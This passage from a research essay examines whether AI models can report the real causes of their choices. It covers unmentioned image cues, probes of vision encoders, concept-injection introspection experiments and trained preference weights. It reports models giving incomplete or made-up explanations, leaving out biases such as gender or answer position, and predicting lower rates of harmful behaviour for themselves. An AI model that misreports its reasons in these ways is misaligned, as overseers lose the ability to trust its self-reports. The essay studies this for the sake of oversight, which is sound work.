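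Selection could account for much of the rest. The search compared each new picture with the current best one and kept the winner, so it could have made progress even if the explanations were useless. Suppose that only one random edit in ten is an improvement. With one new edit per round, the chance of at least one improvement in 17 rounds would be 83%. Cherep and colleagues ran a version with only one new edit per round, which took 17.9 rounds on average. It still did better than the method based on Feedback Descent, a search technique described below, though by a smaller margin. This shows that the search does not depend on having several candidates in each round, but it does not rule out selection, because each round's winner still carried over to the next.

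Experiments with text show how to separate the two explanations, though their results differ. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) used a similar loop to design drug-like molecules. The average score was 9.91 with full written feedback, 8.17 when the model learned only whether each molecule was better than the last, and 7.81 when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it described the wrong molecules. The content of the feedback clearly mattered, but it came from chemical databases and software that calculated the molecules' properties, not from a model explaining its own preferences.

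In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used feedback to improve the instructions given to a model that answered science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. In some runs they based the feedback on deliberately wrong answers. They found no significant loss of accuracy on the final test, although they had too few runs to rule out small losses. They think the feedback mostly led to general advice, such as avoiding the answer "unknown", which helps even when the feedback is wrong about a particular question.

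The explanations for the photographs could likewise have been generic. "Warmer light would help" is good general advice about hotel pictures, so a judge could produce it without any information about why it had rejected a particular one. Shuffling the explanations would have tested this directly, but Cherep and colleagues report no such run.

Only Gemini 3 Flash supplied explanations during the search, yet the final pictures worked about as well on Qwen3-VL (73% of comparisons), one of the other eight models, as on Gemini 3 Flash (72%). If the explanations had drawn on knowledge of Gemini's own preferences, one might expect the edits to work best on Gemini. The result fits better with the idea that the explanations drew on widely shared beliefs about attractive photographs, which is also how Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices. It doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since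 the models may have similar preferences.

The question also helped the judges by directing them to "specific visual aspects" and giving examples, such as decor and staging for hotels. The judges had to say what would have changed their choice, rather than what had caused it, which makes their answers easier to check than ordinary explanations. A researcher could make only the change a judge named and see whether the judge switched, then do the same with a change suggested by a different model that had seen the pictures but not the choice. If the judge's own suggestions changed its choice more often, its explanations would show some self-knowledge.

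### Removing an influence without naming it

Cherep and colleagues also tried to make choices fairer by making the photographs look more alike. Before a model chose between two pictures, another model listed every visual difference it could find, and the image generator tried to remove them. After three passes, the models still preferred the optimised pictures, but less strongly. They also changed their choice more often when the order of the pictures changed, as one would expect if the pictures had become harder to tell apart.

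The researchers also tested this with 40 people. For hotels, they chose the optimised picture over the original in 72% of comparisons before the treatment and 57% after it.

This remedy doesn't require the choosing model to identify what influenced it. But the model that prepares the pictures still has to put the differences into words, so it may miss one that is hard to describe. It may also remove differences that a customer would want the agent to consider, such as one hotel's better furniture. The treatment changed the original photographs as well as the edited ones, sometimes by giving them features of the other picture.

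### How to test for reports of styling

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring reports of page styling. The researchers tested six web agents on 16 "dark patterns", which are page designs that manipulate users, such as pre-ticked boxes or an option made more prominent than the others. They recorded whether each agent avoided the dark pattern and whether it recognised in its reasoning that the design was manipulative.

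No agent recognised more than six of the 16 designs, and most recognised three or four. All six agents avoided the trap that relied on visual prominence, often without recognising such tricks. In another task, where the page used emotional language or images to promote an option, GPT-4o explained its choice as "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". The trap had failed, so this explanation could be complete and accurate. Tang and colleagues measured whether agents recognised manipulation, which is different from reporting an influence. An agent could say that a large button had influenced its choice without calling the button deceptive.

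Explanations of shopping choices can be incomplete even when all the relevant facts are in the text. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that shopping agents sometimes identified the cheapest or highest-rated product, then chose another without giving any specific justification. Readers can see that such an explanation is incomplete, but they would have no sign of this if an agent chose an item because of its orange background and praised its price.

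A method for testing decisions based on text could be adapted to page styling. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) change one factor in an application for a loan, a job or a university place, and look at the cases where the model's decision changes. They flag the factor if it has a significant effect but the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases. Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. They also found that some models were influenced by how formally an applicant wrote, which is perhaps the nearest thing in text to page styling.

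For a web page, the researcher would change the background colour and apply the same rule to the agent's reasoning. A font that had no effect could serve as a control, as the power-saw noise did for people. This method would still test only influences that have names, because Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to propose each factor in words and look for it in the reasoning.

The test could also use the rival sets of edited photographs. Models strongly preferred one set to another, although the automated summaries described them with nearly the same themes. Readers would see only a model's explanations and predict which picture it would choose from a new pair. If they could do so, the model would have put into words a preference that the summaries had missed.

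## Why does an image cue go unmentioned?

If a web agent picks a hotel partly because its listing has an orange background, but then explains the choice by praising the price, its explanation is incomplete. The omission doesn't show why the agent left out the colour. The colour may never have reached the language model in a form it could describe. The model may have had no word for the colour, or had one but treated the colour as an improper reason to give. Or the explanation may just list what generally makes hotels attractive and have little to do with this choice.

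Several of these explanations can be true at once, but telling them apart matters because a larger vocabulary would help only if a missing word is the obstacle.

### Does the information get through?

Image encoders often hold information that the complete model fails to use. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their encoders on tasks that require looking but no background knowledge. In one task, the model sees a photograph with one dot and a second photograph of the same scene, from another angle or in different light, with four dots. It has to say which of the four marks the same spot as the first dot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers bypassed the language model and picked the dot whose vector was most similar to the original dot's.

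The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the four encoders they tested, Meta's DINOv2.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Complete VLM | Complete VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is nearer? | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Same spot in the same scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part of a similar object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

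On two of these tasks, the VLM did worse than with a blank image. The depth comparison is less direct than the others because the researchers trained an extra component to read depth from the encoder.

They then looked for where the information was lost. The image vectors still supported good answers after the projection layer and through most of the language model. Searching for a better prompt helped only slightly. On most tasks, retraining part of the language model improved the answers more than retraining the same number of parameters in the encoder or the projection layer. So the language model received the information but used it poorly.

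*Vision language models are blind* (2024) had reported a similar result for simple drawings. Models had difficulty judging whether two circles overlapped, although a simple classifier could determine this from the encoder's output. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a classifier reading one older model's image vectors recognised objects in photographs with 98% accuracy, while the model's written answers were right 38% of the time. But the same paper found that encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly, so some information is already missing from their output.

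Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each problem occurs. They asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of an object. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors) to check whether the right answer was present inside the model. They estimate that it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

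A probe can miss information or appear to find it by chance, so the paper also calculates a lower bound. It tests the probe on pictures in which the relevant part is harder to see, which shows how often the probe finds nothing when there is little to find. The bound is 1 − (failure rate on the original pictures / failure rate on the degraded pictures). For example, failure rates of 30% and 77% would give 1 − 0.30/0.77, or 61%. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

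Their probe checks whether the image vectors favour the right word, such as "yellow", over rival words, so it can find only information that a word can describe. Shahgir and colleagues tested shapes that have no name by asking models to match a random squiggle to one of four others. The smallest Qwen3-VL model was right 29.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a direct comparison of its internal vectors was right 74.2% of the time. For familiar shapes such as stars, the same model was right 97.3% of the time when it reasoned in text first.

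These studies are about information that should have affected an answer and didn't. An unmentioned cue did affect the answer, so it must have reached the language model in some form, but information about where the effect came from may not have. For example, if a thicker box makes an object look nearer before the image information reaches the language model, the model might receive a signal for "near" but none for "thick". This plausibly explains some omissions, but testing it requires asking the model whether one box is thicker than the other, and studies of planted cues have rarely included such a question.

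### Can words reach a texture?

Texture is a good test of whether models leave cues out of their explanations because they lack words for them. English has the general word "texture" and words for some kinds, such as "furry", but most textures have no name.

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues created pictures in which shape and texture suggest different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Answering "cat" rather than "elephant" shows reliance on shape over texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition network, did so 22% of the time.

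Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the same pictures to vision-language models (VLMs). When asked a neutral question, the models relied on shape in roughly 53% to 74% of answers. Changing only the wording, for example by asking the model to identify the primary shape, moved one model's share of shape answers between 49% and 72% without much effect on accuracy. Replacing "shape" or "texture" with synonyms also worked to some extent, so the models seem to have linked the meanings of these words to features of the images.

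Human participants also followed such instructions only partly. When Geirhos's team told them to ignore shape and identify the texture, they still relied on shape about 70% of the time.

The word "texture" can therefore make a VLM rely more on texture. But the experiment did not test whether a model can go from a texture that affected its answer to words about that texture, as a report requires. It also avoided the difficulty of describing textures, because each one came from a familiar object and the answer options were the names of those objects. A model could respond to elephant skin by choosing "elephant". A texture that belongs to no familiar object would be a harder test.

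Training may also make hard-to-name features less influential. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that image encoders trained with guidance from language relied less on texture and more on shape than standard encoders. If this is generally true, models trained on captions may have fewer hard-to-name influences to report.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues extended the method to seven sets of conflicting cues in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026). Some pictures had one object on the left and another on the right, or the name of one object printed across a photograph of another. Others blended the coarse outlines of one photograph with the fine detail of a second, or used a different photograph for each of the red, green and blue parts of the image.

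The researchers used a probe to measure how easily each cue could be read from a model's internal vectors. They tested whether words could direct the model to a cue by giving it instructions tailored to that cue, such as asking which option best describes the left half of the image. They also gave models five solved examples in which the answer always followed one cue, and asked them to explain the pattern.

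| Conflicting cues | Best probe accuracy | Choices that followed the instruction | Explanations that named the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 96–99% | about 100% | often |
| Printed word and pictured object | 96–99% | 96–100% | 74–100% (printed word) |
| Foreground and background | up to 86% | 54–76% | 5% or fewer |
| Coarse outline and fine detail | up to 72% | 48–68% | 5% or fewer |
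| Red, green and blue | up to 49% | little change | 5% or fewer |

"Foreground", "background" and "red" are ordinary words, yet the models almost never used them to explain the pattern. Instead, they suggested rules such as choosing "the most prominent object". This is evidence against the idea that models leave out cues mainly because they lack words. The probe results fit the models' failures better than the availability of words does, but they are not a full explanation either, because a probe could usually distinguish foreground from background.

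The researchers also trained small sets of extra vectors to make models choose by either the foreground or the background, and added them to the image's own vectors. In two models, this raised the share of choices that followed the targeted part to at least 96.9%. These models could therefore choose on this basis, although an instruction in plain English had mostly failed to make them do so.

The squiggles provide the best evidence that a missing word can itself cause errors. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched 57.1% of them correctly when it answered directly, but only 37.7% when it reasoned in text first. With familiar shapes, it was right more than 99% of the time either way. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the drop to invented descriptions. For example, one model matched two squiggles because both supposedly had a "roof-like" top.

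They also decoded the image vectors at each layer of another model into the nearest word. For a star, the words were unrelated at first, then included "triangle" and "pointed", and finally reached "star". For a squiggle, one vector decoded to "legs". A model explaining a choice that a squiggle had influenced might make a similar error, so a model could describe a cue without a name falsely as well as fail to mention it.

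The results for paintings are harder to interpret. When the task was to find a painting in the same style, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 73.0% of the time for painters it could identify and 37.2% for others. But comparing its vectors directly was also less accurate for painters it couldn't identify (51.2%, against 68.2% for those it could). The model may therefore have had less visual information about these paintings, as well as no name to match.

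### When the cue has a name but sounds like a bad reason

Models also fail to mention the influence of cues that they can see and name. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked 12 vision-language models to classify birds as water birds or land birds in pictures where the background did not always match the bird. They also asked the models whether celebrities in a set of photographs had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that set.

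All 12 models did better when the background matched the bird, and they cited the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of their reasoning texts. Most of them also did better when a person's gender matched their hair colour, but 11 of the 12 never cited gender as a reason, and the other did so in 1% of its texts. Many of the texts mentioned the person's gender without citing it as a reason, so the models could identify gender and put it into words.

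Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Models would then mention a lake, which is fair evidence that a bird is a water bird, more readily than a person's gender, which is poor evidence of their hair colour. Training against gender stereotypes might make models even less likely to mention gender, but the experiment did not test this.

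The two cues also differed in strength. The background changed accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, depending on the model. For gender, five of the 12 models had gaps of 4 points or less, and one of those gaps was in the opposite direction. If gender hardly affected a model's answers, the model was right not to mention it as an influence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro provides a fairer comparison because its gaps were similar, at 7 points for the background and 5 for gender. Yet it credited the background in 70% of its texts and gender in none, which the small difference in effect size can hardly explain. The 70% figure also looks suspiciously high. If the background changed only about 7% of the answers, the model may cite backgrounds whether or not they affected its answer.

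The same researchers ran a text-only experiment, where lost visual information could not be the problem. They gave language models solved examples containing a cue they classed as easy, medium or difficult. With the easy cue, the example answers leaned towards a particular culture, historical period or way of framing events. With the medium cue, an asterisk marked the correct option. With the difficult cue, the correct option always came first.

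Models often acknowledged the easy cues. Whether or not they were trained to reason, they rarely acknowledged that the answer had always been in the first position, even when this had changed their own answer. The cue is easy to put into words ("the answer was always A"), so a lack of vocabulary cannot explain why they didn't mention it. They may have left it out because it seemed an arbitrary basis for an answer, just as position might seem to a shopper an arbitrary reason to choose a pair of stockings.

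However, the easy cues also had the largest effects on accuracy, and a pattern spread over several examples is harder to spot than a mark on the page. The researchers did not check whether the models could identify the pattern when asked. They say they have no theory of why models acknowledge some cues more than others.

### Explanations that would fit any model

A model might also leave out a cue because its explanation comes from general beliefs about how such choices work. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people's explanations arise this way, and supported the idea by showing that outsiders could guess what participants would say. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied a similar test to language models.

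The researchers used nine existing tests of behaviour, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. One test records how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, in each of many exam subjects. The researchers then asked 12 models to predict their own rates, and calculated how well the predictions tracked the real differences between situations.

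When the models received only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when the same models saw those questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation with their own behaviour was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a given model's behaviour at 0.35. The other models' answers would therefore have been at least as useful for predicting a model's behaviour as its own.

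The models' answers were not entirely generic, since predictions based on the exact questions added a little information beyond what other models' behaviour revealed (a correlation of 0.12). The figure of 0.04 also partly reflects denial, because some models gave a rate of zero for every situation, which the researchers scored as no correlation. For harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. This also supports the explanation that models avoid admitting to things that sound bad.

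Predicting a rate across many situations also differs from explaining one choice while its causes are still in the model's input. None of the tests used images.

Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to image cues in *A Heart Means Recursion*. They asked three models to write a short program that visits every item in a branching data structure. A loop and recursion, in which a function calls itself, are both good solutions. With the problem, the models received a picture of a simple coloured shape and an instruction to look at it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 used recursion every time they were shown a red heart, but never in the 20 programs each wrote without a picture.

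The researchers tested 288 combinations of shape and colour, and compared their effects with the reasoning Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote. Claude provided no reasoning. The table shows how often the reasoning cited the shape as relevant to the choice.

| Model | Shapes that shifted the choice | Shapes that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.4% | 74.7% |

The right-hand column shows how often models credit a cue that had no effect, so it serves the same purpose as the power saw in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. Gemini credited ineffective shapes almost as often as effective ones, and GPT-5.4 credited ineffective shapes more often, so these texts would have given a reader little idea which shapes mattered.

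Gemini also dismissed the shape as irrelevant in 71.5% of the texts written with an effective one, but this figure overstates its errors, because many of those programs would probably have been the same without the shape. The researchers also counted any shift of at least 10 percentage points as an effect, which is a difference of only two programs out of the 20 per shape. Gemini used recursion 40% of the time without a picture, so a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Some of the "effective" shapes probably had no effect, which would make the two columns look more alike than they should.

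Asking the models directly worked little better. When the researchers asked whether each shape, such as a heart, suggested recursion or a loop, the models' answers correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.31) with the shapes' actual effects.

A heart is easy to name, but in this experiment the words "an image of a pink heart" caused little or no shift towards recursion, unlike the picture itself. Across the 288 combinations, the effects of pictures and captions were only weakly related. Rotating a shape or scrambling its pixels weakened the effect, so the models were responding to something about how the shape looked. "The heart in the picture influenced me" would still have been an adequate report, but a model that tried to infer the picture's effect from the word "heart" would probably be wrong.

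### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Models also fail to report the influence of gender, answer position and red hearts, which are easy to name, so their silence about a texture is not evidence that it can't be described in words. To show that difficulty in naming a cue causes the silence, an experimenter would have to compare cues that have similar effects and are equally acceptable as reasons, but differ in how easily they can be named. The experimenter would also have to check that the model can detect each cue when asked. None of the experiments described so far meets all of these conditions.

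Suppose a model chooses between two kettles, each photographed in front of a patterned wall. Some patterns have everyday names, such as stripes or polka dots. A program generates the others, and the experimenter keeps those that people cannot agree on how to describe briefly. Researchers also use agreement between people's descriptions to compare the codability of smells and colours, meaning how easily they can be put into words. Testing for agreement is safer than assuming that a generated pattern has no name, because some will look like tree bark or frost.

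The experimenter then measures how much more often the model chooses a kettle in front of each pattern than one in front of a plain wall. Adjusting the contrast could give a named and an unnamed pattern about the same effect, say 15 percentage points. With 400 trials for each version, the standard error of each effect would be about 3.5 points, so confirming a close match would take several thousand trials. Neither pattern is evidence of a kettle's quality, so both should seem equally poor reasons for choosing it. People could rate the pictures to confirm this.

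To check whether the model can detect the pattern, the experimenter shows it one of the photographs in a new conversation and asks it to pick the matching wall from four pictures. The model needs no word for the pattern to do this. If it does worse with the unnamed patterns, it might fail to report them because it detects them poorly, not because it lacks words for them. A correct match would show only that the model can identify the pattern when asked, but it might not have the same access to that information while choosing a kettle.

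The last step is to ask the model to explain its choice. A judge looking for a set phrase would favour the stripes, so each explanation needs two scores. The first is whether it mentions that the wall affected the choice, which is possible for either kind of pattern with words like "the pattern behind it". The second is whether readers who see only the explanation can pick the right pattern from four samples. If the explanations mentioned the influence of both kinds of wall equally often, but readers could identify only the named patterns, the lack of a name would be making the reports less specific. If they mentioned the influence of unnamed patterns less often, the lack of a name would also be affecting whether models report the influence at all.

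Models might well fail to mention the wall whether or not its pattern has a name. If so, the experimenter could use the same patterns but ask the models to choose wallpaper instead of a kettle. The pattern would then be a proper reason for the choice, so any remaining difference between named and unnamed patterns would be easier to see. The experimenter could also include, as a control, patterns that don't affect the choice of kettle, to check whether the explanations come from general beliefs.

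Finally, the experimenter could show a model its own choice of kettle but tell it that another assistant made the choice. If the model then said the wall influenced the choice, but didn't say so when explaining the choice as its own, reluctance to give improper reasons would be the more likely cause of its not mentioning the wall.

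## Can models report causes that researchers place inside them?

When a model's explanation leaves out an image cue, researchers know what they changed in the picture but not what the change did inside the model. They can avoid this by placing the cause inside the model. Some add a pattern to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. Others train preferences into a model and ask it what it prefers. The cause can be one that nobody has words for, such as a random direction in activation space.

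### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a technique called concept injection. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words. The remainder is a vector that mostly reflects bread.
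3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that half of the trials will include a thought about a specific word.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While it reads the question and replies, keep adding the bread vector to its activations.

The injection replaces the activations *h* at one layer with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the concept vector and *α* sets the strength. Nothing in the conversation mentions bread, so a model that names it can't have taken the answer from the text.

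A model could still appear to succeed without detecting the injection. The injection makes it more likely to write about bread, so it might write the word first and then report an injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before naming the concept, or in the same statement. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one.

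Two checks address simpler explanations. The first tested whether an injection makes the model say "yes" to anything. The same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The second tested whether the model claims a detection so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials.

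The result depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Models in ordinary use aren't told that someone may have tampered with their activations either.

Another of the experiments shows that an internal cause can change a self-report without making it true. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often said it had meant to, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting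 the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the answer seems to depend on a check of earlier activations, but the check gave Claude no information about why those activations contained bread.

### Directions that mean nothing

Every concept vector in the main experiment came from a word, so each had a correct name. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which are much closer to influences that have no description. Opus 4.1 reported no injections until these vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that strength it reported one in 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors, by contrast, worked best at strengths 2 and 4.

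With no false alarms in 100 ordinary trials, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 300. It is still weak evidence of detection, because Lindsey checked for a general tendency to say "yes" only when injecting concept vectors, not random ones. Very strong injections can also make the model incoherent.

At strength 4, the model detected reversed concept vectors (−*v* instead of *v*) about as often as ordinary ones. The opposite of bread, for example, has no obvious meaning, so the lack of an obvious name doesn't seem to prevent detection.

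The model seems unable to give a useful description of vectors that have no natural description in words. Given random or reversed vectors, it named things like "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made these answers up, but nobody can check because nobody knows what the vectors represent in the model.

The wording of the experiment also encouraged made-up answers. Researchers told the model that any injected thought would be about a specific word, so replying "something is there, but no word fits it" would have contradicted the instructions. The shoppers who had to explain why they preferred one of several identical stockings were in a similar position. In a better test of nameless directions, researchers would tell the model that some injections have no name and let it say when it detects one.

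### Why so many apples?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large, openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored separately whether a model detected an injection and whether it identified the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but identified the concept in only 1% to 14%. For Llama, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

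When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when someone just asks it to name a word, so its guesses seem to reflect what it says by default.

The language model that judged the replies counted any related word as correct, such as "weather" for lightning, so the scoring partly guaranteed that wrong guesses would be unrelated to the injected concept. The small share of guesses that were even loosely related to the concept is better evidence that the models had little information about it. That share was higher for Llama, which named the right concept or a related one in about two-fifths of its detections at its best layer.

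But even a correct name may not come from detection. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model detects only that something is unusual. The injection, which continues while the model writes, then pushes its text towards the concept. Three further experiments support this explanation:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word. This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the out-of-place word caused no false alarms.
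- They stopped the injection just before Qwen began to reply. It detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

If this is right, the word "bread" in a reply is partly an effect of the injection, not a report based on examining it. The two would be hard to tell apart with named concepts, because the injection supplies the right word. With a random direction, which supplies no particular word, the model gives its default guess.

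The models' activations also showed signs of the injection when the models said they had detected nothing. Lederman and Mahowald converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. In these trials, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, compared with trials without one. Later layers reversed this. The same injections did not have this effect on simple factual questions where the right answer was "no".

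A model may therefore detect an influence that it cannot describe, or detect one and then deny it. For someone overseeing a model, "something unusual is affecting me" would be a useful warning, even if the model then named the wrong cause. But the model never encountered injections in training, and one explanation Lindsey suggests is a mechanism that responds to abnormal activations. Warm light in a hotel photograph produces no such abnormality, so it might influence a choice without triggering a warning. The injections in these trials also weren't tied to a choice, so the trials cannot show whether a model would report that an injection had changed its decision.

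### Detecting an injection or just something odd

The evidence that models detect injections is weaker at some layers than at others. Lederman and Mahowald showed models a conversation between a researcher and a different model, then asked whether that other model had received an injection. The models being asked had no evidence about this, but they often said yes when the researchers injected a concept into them. At many layers, they said yes as often as when they were asked about themselves.

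They then asked Qwen some stranger questions at a layer where this problem was small. At one setting, it said it could feel hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injections into itself much more often at that setting, so those reports seem to involve more than a tendency to say yes.

The researchers had earlier found that the model gave more reports when asked about itself than when asked about another model, and they interpreted this as evidence of "direct access" to its own state. They lost confidence after testing longer prompts. Their questions about another model had been longer, and similarly long questions about the model itself also produced few reports at early layers. With a short prompt, reports about another model became much more common, though often still less common than reports about itself.

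Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined what the models were detecting. They added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone but told the model, in an ordinary sentence in the prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified the gaslight trials as injections.

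This was arguably the closest available answer, since something had been done to the model. But the models also failed when they could choose a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly reported nothing. Singh and colleagues conclude that the detections may only reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They could not test whether Claude models would do better because they had no access to their activations.

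This criticism is part of a wider dispute about privileged access, which is knowledge a system has of its own states that an outside observer could not get from its behaviour alone. Singh and colleagues say that a test of privileged access must at least be impossible to pass using the input text. Concept injection meets this condition by design, but they say that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own state as a state, and not just react to it. For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate without representing what an activation is.

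Oversight may depend on which kind of process produces an accurate warning, because the two kinds could fail in different cases. The simple program would miss any influence that changed the direction of the activations without making them larger. Singh and colleagues suggest testing for this by separating the supposed cause from the signal, for example by using unaltered activations that are large and altered activations of normal size.

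### Stating weights that no text contained

Injected concepts are artificial disturbances, but researchers can also train a model to have a lasting preference. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. A computer gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total:

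score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and size a weight of −50, and is choosing between two flats that differ only in these attributes. One scores 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.9 for size, for a total of 40 − 45 = −5. The other scores 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 32 − 10 = 22, so Macbeth chooses the second, smaller flat.

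The researchers showed the models 50 such choices for each character but never the weights. They then had the models choose between new pairs of options and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. The estimated weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

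| Model | Correlation with the weights in use, after training on choices | Same model before that training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The untrained models, which had only common sense to go on, did hardly better than guessing. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The trained models also could not work out their weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

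This is good evidence that a model can put into words something that no text described to it. The pattern was spread over dozens of choices, and the model had to turn it into explicit numbers.

But the attributes had names, even though their weights did not. The question also listed the attributes, so the models did not have to identify them before reporting how much each one mattered. The people who accurately reported their own weights when choosing homes had the same help. If Macbeth's choices had depended on a texture in photographs of the flats, a model would first have had to find a way to refer to it.

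### Stored knowledge or live monitoring

A model might report its weights accurately by recalling a stored fact rather than by observing its decision. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given the model such a fact about Macbeth's taste in flats. Similarly, someone can know that they dislike noisy restaurants without noticing what made them choose a particular restaurant tonight. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect. Singh and colleagues consider the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that it leaves this question open.

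Stored knowledge could help a model report a stable visual preference, such as one for warm light in hotel photographs. It would not help if an unusual combination of light and layout influenced a single choice. To report that influence, the model would have to monitor the decision itself.

The reports show more or less privileged access depending on what an outside observer is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer limited to a single conversation could not work out the weights, but one who could ask the model for many choices could estimate them, as the researchers did. Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a model's one-line answer might still have an advantage over an analysis of dozens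 of choices, but only if it were accurate enough.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside a model. They trained Qwen3-32B on the same sort of choices, adjusting only a small add-on, not the original weights. They never trained it to report anything. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

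The attribute names and the scale were the same throughout, so a lack of vocabulary cannot explain the poor early reports. Accuracy seems to have depended on where the model stored its preferences. When the researchers removed the add-on one layer at a time, they found that the later version relied on preferences stored five or six layers earlier. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained later layers too.

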